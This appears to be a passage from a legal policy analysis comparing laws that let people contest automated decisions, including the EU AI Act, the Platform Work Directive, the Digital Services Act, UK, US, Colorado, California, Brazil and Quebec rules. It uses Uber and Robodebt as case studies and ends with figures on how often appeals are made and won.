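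The foundation WIE International has brought a separate collective action in the Netherlands for people who have driven for Uber since December 2020 in any of seven countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve action*, an extract from its claim, the foundation argues that the automated systems that set drivers' pay and allocate rides violate Article 22 and have reduced many drivers' earnings. The consultancy Oxera, in a preliminary study for the foundation, estimated that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch data set ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, the share was 66.7 per cent and the average loss £5,337.

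These figures come from one side, and no court has tested them. They suggest that about half of the Dutch drivers did not lose money, so this dispute is more complicated than one about blocked accounts. A driver who now earns more per hour may not want the system to change. The foundation can speak for the group on whether the system is lawful, but it can't assume that every driver would prefer the same replacement.

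### The same cases under the proposed GDPR changes

WIE International's estimate relies on ride data that drivers obtained through access requests, and the Digital Omnibus could give companies more grounds for refusing such requests. The European Trade Union Institute studied how the Commission's proposal would apply to four workplace cases if the facts stayed the same. These included the cases of the six drivers who wanted data from Uber and the four drivers whom Uber had deactivated.

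The most important change for the six drivers is the new ground for refusing access requests made for purposes other than data protection. In 2021, Uber and Ola argued that the drivers were abusing their rights by seeking data to strengthen their position in collective bargaining, but the court rejected this, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. The companies would have had a better chance under the Commission's wording. The study also predicts that workers would have to make more specific requests, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know what data the company holds, and that they would more often need a lawyer to dispute a refusal.

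The EU's data protection bodies proposed a narrower rule in their opinion on the package. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that they welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to require abusive intention. Having another purpose would not be enough, since the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights. Under that rule, the drivers' interest in collective bargaining would not have been a reason to refuse them.

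The looser contract exception would have strengthened Uber's position against the four deactivated drivers, but not enough for Uber to win. Uber would still have owed them the GDPR's three safeguards, and the three drivers who had received a final decision without a hearing could have argued that Uber had denied them these safeguards. The symbolic review in Kraków would have been just as weak a defence against that claim.

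The study's method is limited because all four cases had gone well for workers or led to enforcement. Rerunning them under a changed law could show that the change would hurt workers or make no difference, but could hardly show that it would help. Cases that workers had lost might have revealed benefits, if there are any.

### Automated recruitment in 2027

The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment as the subject of its 2027 joint enforcement action, in which national authorities investigate the same issue in parallel. Recruitment will test the definition of human involvement in a way that Uber's deactivations did not, because Uber's employees had each driver's case in front of them, while recruitment software often determines which applications a human sees.

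Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the first 100 applications, ignores the ranking from then on and chooses whom to interview. If the employer says that an experienced person made the selection, that is true for the 100 applicants whose applications she read. The other 900 were rejected because of the ranking, and she had no influence on that unless she sometimes looked further down the list. An authority that asks only whether a human took part in the hiring process would miss them, so it needs to ask whether a human was involved in rejecting each applicant. Rejected applicants are also the least likely to complain, because a rejection letter looks the same whether or not anyone has read the application.

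## Rights to challenge decisions in other laws

Legislatures have also put rights against automated decisions into laws on AI, platform work, social media and consumer credit. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban propose a way to classify such laws and argue for a general right to contest.

Kaminski and Urban observe that American proposals for regulating algorithms relied mostly on measures aimed at whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments. An audit can show that a model wrongly refuses one group more often than another, but it is unlikely to find the one file that lists an income of 2,100 instead of 2,700. They therefore want individuals to have a right to contest decisions, modeled on due process, in addition to system-wide regulation. They also warn that people tend to trust a computer's output too much, which can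 prejudice a reviewer against anyone who disputes it.

Constitutional due process restrains governments, but most lenders and employers are private. Kaminski and Urban argue that a statutory right can serve the same values when a company makes the decision, and they study laws that already require companies to hear disputes quickly and in large numbers. They sort these laws into four types by whether each law fixes the procedure in advance or sets a general standard for someone to interpret later, and whether it gives people only a procedure or also a substantive right.

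- **A detailed procedure with a substantive right:** the American law on credit card charges. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge, the card issuer must settle the matter within two billing cycles, and she can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The statute lists what counts as a billing error, so she knows what she has to show.
- **A detailed procedure alone:** the American system for copyright complaints. It tells a platform when to take material down and when to put it back, without requiring the platform to judge who is right.
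- **A general standard with a substantive right:** the EU's "right to be forgotten". People can have some search results about them removed, but the search engine has to weigh each case.
- **A general standard alone:** the GDPR's right to contest, which leaves open both the procedure and what counts as a good challenge.

The credit card law gives the most to the person who complains, but legislatures can't simply copy it, because it lists errors that everyone can recognise, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. Nobody could write a comparable list of the ways an employer might choose the wrong candidate.

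### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, gives people no right to contest a decision, so it doesn't fit any of the four types. Under *Article 86* (European Commission), a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 86 doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision, and it sets no deadline for the explanation.

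Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes based on the software's output. This is its main advantage over the GDPR as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal interpreted it in the Uber cases. Article 86 adds little for solely automated decisions, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. That seems too pessimistic about partly human decisions, which the GDPR's right does not cover.

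It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by moving the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it.

However, Article 86 depends on provisions that the EU did postpone. The rule that makes a listed system "high-risk" is in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no such system exists in law until December 2027. Chapter III also contains the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system on them. Until that duty applies, a person may have a right to an explanation without anyone having to tell her that such a system was used.

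The amended Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of that model went on sale before that date. If a credit-scoring product first went on sale in 2025 and its design stays the same, a lender that buys it in 2029 could claim that it owes refused applicants no explanation under Article 86. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A court might decide that this exemption covers only technical requirements, which are expensive to meet once a system is on sale, but as worded it covers the whole regulation.

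Enforcement is also uncertain. People can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but Article 86 isn't among the duties that carry the Act's standard fines, so the penalty for ignoring a request depends on national law.

### Reasons and review for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gives couriers and drivers much stronger rights, whether or not they are employees. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name a contact person the worker can discuss the facts with. A worker who asks for a review must get a precise written answer within two weeks. These rights also cover decisions that software supported but did not make.

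If a decision violated the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or abandoning it. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, the directive combines a fairly detailed procedure with some substantive protection. A driver who thinks the platform gives customer ratings too much weight still has to show that this violates a right, which is harder than showing that it is unwise.

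Uber's defence that its suspensions were usually brief would not have worked under the directive, which requires a human to decide even a one-day suspension. The drawback is that a platform can't let software block a driver whom a passenger has just accused of assault. It needs someone on duty at all hours, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

Data protection authorities enforce these provisions and can impose fines as large as those under the GDPR. But member states first have to put the directive into national law, and their deadline was 2 December 2026. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow in August. The Czech Republic had published a draft law but expected its key provisions to take effect only on 1 January 2027, a month late. According to Eurofound's *Germany advances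 transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), Germany had no published draft in late September, when the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the government for a bill. Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS wrote *From gig to guarantee*.

The delay matters to workers because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A courier in a country that hasn't passed a law implementing the directive therefore can't insist on an answer within two weeks. Her country's courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and she may be able to claim damages from the state for its delay, but neither is a quick way to get a suspended account back.

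### Removed posts and suspended accounts

Social media companies use software to decide which posts to remove and which accounts to suspend. Such a decision can cause a small shop to lose customers and can also affect the political part of Nussbaum's tenth capability, which includes protection for free speech. The EU's Digital Services Act covers these decisions whether software or an employee makes them.

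The platform must tell the user what it has done and why, including whether it used automated means. She then has six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not leave the outcome to software alone. If the complaint shows that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

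A user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs her little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if she wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, so if a platform removes a video three weeks before an election, the user may not win until after the vote. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, and only a court can force it to restore the post.

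The procedure is detailed, but it mostly tests whether the platform applied its own terms correctly. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) think this kind of challenge misses what matters most. They argue that AI moderation turns one predetermined trade-off between free speech and harmful content into a rule for everyone, with no adequate way to contest it. Law in a democracy, by contrast, lets people keep arguing about the trade-off. A user who gets her satirical cartoon restored has shown that it was satire, but she hasn't made the platform reconsider how it treats satire.

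The Digital Services Act gives her limited grounds to challenge a platform's terms, because platforms must have due regard for fundamental rights when they apply them. She could argue that a term is unacceptable if applying it suppresses legitimate political speech. But the platform can ignore an out-of-court body that agrees with her, so the strongest challenge to its rules still comes from regulators, who can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

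### Britain's wider permission to automate

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets an organisation rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, when it makes a solely automated decision with significant effects. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

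The organisation must give the person information about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention and allow her to contest the result. The government argued that the old article was confusing and discouraged useful automation, and that these safeguards would protect people. Critics such as the Open Rights Group object that the Act leaves individuals to discover and fight bad decisions that the old law would have prohibited, and that ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

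Critics tend to overlook two ways in which the new law is better than Article 22. Its safeguards also cover decisions authorised by statute, whereas Article 22(3) leaves the safeguards for those decisions to the statute itself. It also seems to require organisations to tell people about the particular decision, so that they don't have to guess whether software has rejected them.

In Britain, an employer may lawfully use software to reject 900 of 1,000 job applications even if none of the GDPR's three exceptions applies, provided that it informs the 900 people and has someone competent hear those who object. An applicant whose file lists the wrong qualification may be better off there than in the EU, but one who thinks that no employer should reject people by software alone loses her best argument. Neither British law nor the GDPR gives applicants a right to contest a decision in which a human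 was meaningfully involved.

### Credit files and refusal notices in the United States

American credit law is much older than these statutes, and its protections don't depend on whether software or a loan officer made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If the lender refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Under the federal regulation, the lender can't just cite its internal policies or say she didn't reach a qualifying score. The invented lender would therefore have to give a reason such as "insufficient income", so the applicant would at least know which entry to check.

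Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute anything in it. The agency usually has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete information that is wrong or that it can't verify, so the applicant doesn't have to prove an entry false. The Act combines a detailed procedure with a substantive right, much like the rules for disputing credit card charges.

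Job applicants have an additional protection because employers must give them a copy of a background report before rejecting them based on it. An applicant can then point out an error, such as criminal charges against someone with the same name, before the job goes to someone else, but the Act doesn't specify how long the employer has to wait.

But a successful dispute changes only the credit file. The lender doesn't have to reconsider its earlier refusal, and no reviewer has to hear why the applicant missed a payment while she was in hospital. If the data are accurate, she can challenge the scoring formula only on other legal grounds, such as discrimination.

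Regulators enforce these laws, and individuals can also sue. The Supreme Court limited that right in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). A car dealer had refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because the credit agency TransUnion had flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had suffered a harm that entitled them to sue for damages over the inaccurate alerts.

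The other 6,332 people had the same false alert in their files. The Court treated this as a risk that had not caused harm. On Wolff and de-Shalit's account of security, these people had already lost something, because they couldn't count on being able to buy a car or rent a flat the next time a business asked for their report.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado first tried to regulate whole systems. Its AI Act of 2024 imposed a duty of reasonable care on those who develop and use high-risk AI, but the state replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains that the new law leaves out mandatory risk programmes, impact assessments and the duty of care, and focuses on telling people about adverse decisions. Kaminski and Urban had complained that American proposals neglected individual rights. Colorado now has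 such rights, but it has dropped much of the system regulation they were supposed to supplement.

Colorado's law on automated decision-making takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it covers decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Organisations must tell people that they are using automated technology and describe its role within 30 days of an adverse decision. People can then ask for their data, have factual errors corrected and request human review.

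The version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) that the Senate amended on 6 May could cover a decision made by a human, as long as the software's output was a more than minimal factor that affected the outcome. It excluded content moderation and activities relating to fraud prevention technology, which might rule out challenges to something like Michigan's fraud findings. It covered work only if the work created or might create an employment relationship, so a driver whom a platform treats as self-employed would probably have no claim.

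An organisation must offer human review only where this is commercially reasonable, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). If it offers one, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider relevant evidence. People can't demand the correction of opinions, predictions or scores, so the invented applicant could have her income figure corrected but would need the review to get a new score and the loan.

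Much depends on the rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by the day the law takes effect. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require an organisation to give the main reasons for an adverse decision and disclose any score it relied on, along with the data behind it. Suppose a landlord charges a tenant two months' rent as a deposit because software rates her risk of damaging the flat at 82 out of 100. He would have to tell her the rating and that it came from her rental history and credit score. An employer that inferred a candidate's social class from her address and past jobs would have to disclose the inference.

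The draft sets a lower standard for reasons. It treats "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, although this doesn't tell an applicant what is wrong with either. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of Kerry Thornhill's comment on a revised draft of 6 October, gives a better example. An employer that recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve should say so. The candidate can then dispute the four months, the way the employer counted them or the inference it drew. Thornhill also wants protection from avoidable harm during the review and a record of what the reviewer considered. The state had not adopted these proposals when Thornhill filed the comment in October.

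The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, objects by contrast in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that the draft's definitions are broader than California's and could cover ordinary business activity. This is a fair concern about trivial uses of software, but a narrower definition that excluded every decision involving a human would miss cases like the Michigan fraud findings in which staff had taken part.

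Enforcement is the weakest part of the law. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court. The Senate's version of the bill set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the department would need 0.4 of a full-time position. An applicant who gets no answer from a lender can report the lender, but any action may depend on how many others have also reported it.

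### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's regulations on automated decision-making also start to bind larger companies, but not public agencies, on 1 January 2027. They apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A company can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This standard for human involvement resembles the one Uber failed to meet in Amsterdam.

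California's regulations cover lending, housing, education, health care and work, including work by independent contractors, so a driver who works as a contractor could be better protected there than in Colorado. But Colorado's law covers data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). This matters particularly for loans, because California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already regulates.

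California requires a company to give notice before it uses automated decision-making technology, let people opt out and, on request, explain the logic and the outcome in their case. The company doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. California therefore treats objecting and contesting as substitutes, although people have to opt out before they know the result.

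For some decisions on hiring and the allocation of work, the company doesn't have to offer either one if it uses the software only to assess people's ability or to assign work or pay, and ensures that the software works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This exception puts into law the argument for relying on accuracy instead of appeals. It protects applicants only if someone checks that the company meets these conditions. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the regulations.

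### Brazil and Quebec

Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, even if the effect isn't significant. These include decisions about their credit, work or consumer profile. The law originally required a human to carry out the review, but later changes removed that requirement, so a lender could use software to review a decision made by other software. Such a review might catch a wrong income figure if the applicant has sent a payslip, but it is unlikely to help someone whose hospital stay the software has no way to consider.

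The company must explain its criteria and procedures on request. If it refuses on grounds of trade secrecy, the data protection authority may choose to audit the system for discrimination. One person's request can therefore lead the authority to examine the rule that applies to everyone.

Quebec's law is stronger on notice. Since September 2023, an organisation that makes a decision exclusively by automated means has had to tell the person so by the time it announces the decision. On request, it must disclose the data it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. It must also give the person a chance to present observations to an employee who can review the decision, but the law doesn't state when that employee has to change the result. Quebec's privacy regulator can impose large penalties on organisations that fail to inform people.

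### What each law lets people challenge

The last column of the table shows which of the four targets (data, application, rule and authority) each law lets the affected person challenge. It leaves out claims under discrimination law.

| Law | Partly human decisions | Notice and reasons | Human review | Time limit | Enforcement | Targets opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Covered | Explanation on request | No | None | National authorities | None directly |
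| Platform Work Directive | Covered | Written reasons for serious decisions | Yes | Two weeks for a reply | Data protection authorities, courts | Data, application, authority; rule if it violates rights |
| Digital Services Act | Covered | Yes | Staff supervise complaints | Usually 90 days for outside bodies | National regulators, European Commission, courts | Application; rule to a small extent |
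| UK Act of 2025 | Not covered | Information about the decision | Yes | None in the new articles | Data protection regulator, courts | Data, application; authority if data are sensitive |
| US credit laws | Covered | Yes | No | 30 days for notice, usually 30 for disputes | Regulators, private lawsuits | Data |
| Colorado | Covered | Yes | If commercially reasonable | 30 days for disclosure | Attorney general | Data, application |
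| California | Not covered | Notice before use, explanation on request | If offered instead of an opt-out | 45 days for access, extendable | Privacy agency, attorney general | Data and application, if there is an appeal |
| Brazil | Not covered | Explanation on request | Not required | None for the review | Data protection authority, courts | Data, application |
| Quebec | Not covered | Notice always, reasons on request | Yes | None for the review | Privacy regulator, courts | Data, application |

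Most of these laws do little about the rule behind a decision, as the case of the applicant who missed a payment while in hospital shows. In Quebec or Britain, she could explain the circumstances to an employee, who might make an exception for her. In Colorado, she could do so if the lender found a review commercially reasonable. None of these laws requires the lender to consider whether its formula should penalise illness, and the next applicant with a hospital stay would have to ask for an exception too.

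The Platform Work Directive goes furthest, because a platform that has violated a worker's rights may have to change its system for everyone. It is also the only law in the table that reserves a class of decisions for humans. Once a country has put the directive into law, a courier whose account was closed by software can argue that a human should have made the decision. She doesn't need to show that the decision was wrong.

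## When a person can appeal and still has no control

A courier in a country that has put the Platform Work Directive into law can demand a written answer within two weeks. How much control this gives her depends on things that no directive can guarantee, such as whether the person who writes the answer has read her complaint. A route for challenging decisions is formal if the law provides it. It is effective if people with a good case, given the time, money and skills they really have, can use it to get a wrong decision changed. An effective route has to meet seven conditions:

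1. The person learns of the decision.
2. She gets reasons that are specific to it.
3. She can afford the time and money that an appeal takes.
4. She doesn't have to prove something that people in her position usually can't prove.
5. The reviewer is free to disagree with the software and with the organisation.
6. She keeps the benefit, job or account while the appeal runs.
7. If she wins, the decision-maker changes later decisions of the same kind.

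A wronged person gets a correction only if all of the first five conditions hold for her, so the losses multiply. Suppose that at each of these five stages, 80 per cent of the people who have got that far get through. The share who end up with a corrected decision is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Two thirds of the people with a good case get nothing, even though no single stage looks bad. Perfecting one stage would raise the share who get something from one third to only 41 per cent.

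The sixth condition determines how much winning an appeal helps the person who made it. A tenant who wins her benefit back after losing her flat has not recovered everything she lost because of the mistake. The seventh determines whether her win helps anyone else. An organisation could meet the other six and still make the same mistake about someone new every day, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

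### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits that ran from 2015 to 2019. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit falls as their earnings rise. Like Michigan's fraud system, Robodebt's software averaged people's income, but over a year instead of a quarter. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the software spread the annual income in each person's tax records evenly over the fortnights and treated any excess over what they had reported as undeclared income.

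Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, or $2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The software divides $26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and assigns her an income of $1,000 in each. To keep the sums simple, assume the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

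| Per fortnight | First half-year, in work | Second half-year, out of work |
|---|---|---|
| True income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | $550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | none claimed | $100 |

The software concludes that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850. She owes nothing.

Averaging also understates her income in the months when she worked, but this can't offset the error because she claimed no benefits then. The method is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who move in and out of work seldom do. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that the method was especially likely to give wrong results for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

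### Disproving the debt

The woman's first problem would have been the department's letter. Early versions asked people to check or confirm their annual income and didn't explain that the software would average it. She would have confirmed the correct figure of $26,000 and so helped to create the debt.

A person who understood the accusation still had to refute it. The department invited people to show that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment from those who did not. A lawyer quoted in the legal magazine LSJ says this moved the burden of proof from the agency to benefit recipients. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so in 2016 someone might have needed payslips from a job they had left five years earlier, perhaps with an employer that no longer existed.

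The burden of proof determines which side loses money when records are missing. Suppose 1,000 people receive such a letter, 700 of them owe nothing, and 60 per cent of each group have lost the relevant payslips. If the recipients must disprove the debt, 420 people who owe nothing have to pay. If the department must prove it and can't get the records elsewhere, 180 people who were overpaid keep the money. A government could reasonably dislike both results, but it can get wage records from employers much more easily than a former waitress can.

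Disputing a debt also didn't reliably stop the government from collecting it. The government used private debt collectors and took some people's tax refunds. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry into the affair, later recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows this. It also asked the government to consider the work of legal aid commissions and community legal centres when deciding their funding, which can affect who can afford to appeal.

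### Hundreds of rulings against the scheme

People who got as far as the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, often won. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate and 114 in which it accepted averaging, a rejection rate of 79 per cent. The responsible minister told parliament there were 424 adverse cases. The tribunal's members were clearly free to disagree with the department, so Robodebt met the fifth condition at this level.

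In March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that the debts had no legal basis. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that he held people didn't have to produce payslips to avoid a debt. He ruled against the scheme four more times that year. The department cancelled or recalculated the debts under appeal but kept averaging everyone else's income. It didn't appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions were public. First-tier hearings and rulings were private, and the Royal Commission found that the lack of appeals shielded the government from bad publicity.

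The department also had little financial reason to change course, because an organisation that makes hundreds of thousands of similar decisions can afford to lose to everyone who appeals. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or about $4,070 each. If the 431 debts that the tribunal rejected were of average size, losing them all cost the government about $1.8 million, or 0.1 per cent of the total it was claiming.

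The official who ran the department's internal reviews told the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 tribunal ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Carney told ABC News (2023) that if the department had acted on his decisions, the scheme might have harmed only a few hundred people. That seems too optimistic, since the software had already been running at scale for months by March 2017, but acting on his decisions would have spared most of the people accused later.

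Outside oversight failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. This is a serious problem for relying on auditors in place of appeals, because auditors often depend on the organisation they are auditing for information. The people who decided individual appeals had reached the right answer using only the statute and a few files.

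### How the scheme ended

Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to conclude that the government had let it lapse to avoid scrutiny. He was then free to criticise the scheme openly, and in 2018 he published an article about it. The article and another adverse tribunal ruling prompted the Department of Social Services to ask a law firm for advice. The firm's draft advice, which arrived in August 2018, said that averaging was impermissible, but nobody finalised the draft or acted on it.

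In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which left her with little to sue over. Victoria Legal Aid then sued for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. In September the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law, and in November the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. The same month, the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid.

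The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been flawed from the start. It found that averaging didn't follow the Social Security Act's method of calculation and often gave inaccurate results, and that the demands had caused suffering to recipients and their families. It also found that the proposal the Cabinet decided on in 2015 had mentioned neither averaging nor the legal objections to it. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues while they were preparing that proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including a former minister, of corruption and referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

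The government had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 people. It had paid back $723.1 million, or 96 per cent, by the end of March 2021, according to ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*. The Federal Court approved a first settlement that year, with $112 million in compensation, but later set it aside after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the court approved a further $548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share $475 million of that. The average payment is $3,800. The affair has cost the government more than $2.4 billion.

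Even this compensation requires people to act. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who did not register by 6 March 2026 would get nothing. If most of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts were eligible, fewer than a third registered. Some may have thought the likely sum too small, while others may have moved house or wanted nothing more to do with the matter. The government paid out a much larger share of the refunds, largely because it was responsible for finding the people it owed.

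### What Australia has changed by 2026

The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations of the Royal Commission, some only in principle. Several would stop an agency from ignoring the tribunal again. Staff would have to identify rulings that raise important legal questions and report them to senior officials, and the tribunal's successor would publish significant first-tier welfare decisions. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out the recommendations on how it prepares budget proposals and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

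Two recommendations cover automated decisions in general. The first asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain explanations on agencies' websites, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. The second asks it to consider creating a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025, but in July 2026 the government was only starting to develop one, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports.

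Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would put both recommendations into law. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports her argument that the problem has already returned in aged care. For most of a year, an automated tool decided how much home support older Australians received, and staff could not override it even if they thought the result was wrong. After complaints, an investigation by the Ombudsman and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed changes in cases that are "clearly incorrect". Under that system, an applicant could have had excellent notice, good reasons and a free appeal, but a reviewer who still lacked the power to help her.

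*The ghost of robodebt* (University of Sydney, 2025) describes another set of unlawfully calculated welfare debts, worth $4.31 billion and affecting almost three million people. The government handled these better in one respect: the department stopped collecting them in 2023 while a court considered how to recalculate them, so nobody had to appeal individually to get a pause. But people had already repaid about 91 per cent of the money, and the department resumed collection after the court largely approved the new method. All of the debts still need recalculating.

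### How often people appeal and win

Few people in the United States appeal when they are refused medical care, but most appeals succeed. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans for older and disabled people within the public Medicare programme, require advance approval, called prior authorization, for many expensive services. In 2024 the plans refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals at least partly succeeded. The figures don't separate refusals by software from refusals by staff.

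Newer figures come from data that insurers have had to publish since March 2026. *Where prior authorization stands*, published by Becker's, summarises an analysis of this data by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

| Type of plan, 2025 | Requests refused | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 14% | 47% |
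| Plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces | 18% | 43% |

Appeals were rare in all three groups. The drop from 80.7 to 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage may not mean that appeals have become harder to win, because the two sets of figures come from different sources.

Social media users in the EU win a smaller share of their appeals, but far more appeals in total. According to the European Commission, they have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, about 30 per cent. In the first half of 2025, the independent dispute bodies set up under the Digital Services Act reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52 per cent of the decisions in the cases they closed. That rate is higher partly because one of these bodies, Appeals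 Centre Europe, decides for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed content.

### Why the success rate isn't the error rate

Successful appeals show errors only in the refusals that people appealed, so they cannot establish that 80.7 per cent of all Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 were wrong. Patients who sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 alleged an error rate of over 90 per cent for software that predicts how long people need care after a hospital stay, because more than nine in ten appeals had succeeded. They also alleged that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. (UnitedHealth denies that the software decides what it covers.) Even if both figures are right, they show errors in only about 0.18 per cent of refusals and do not show whether the 99.8 per cent that nobody appealed were wrong.

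The same calculation for Medicare Advantage gives a wide range. If each successful appeal reveals a wrong refusal, the share of refusals known to be wrong is

$$0.115 \times 0.807 \approx 0.093$$

The other 88.5 per cent of refusals went unchallenged. The share of all refusals that were wrong therefore lies between 9.3 per cent, if every unchallenged refusal was right, and 97.8 per cent, if every one was wrong.

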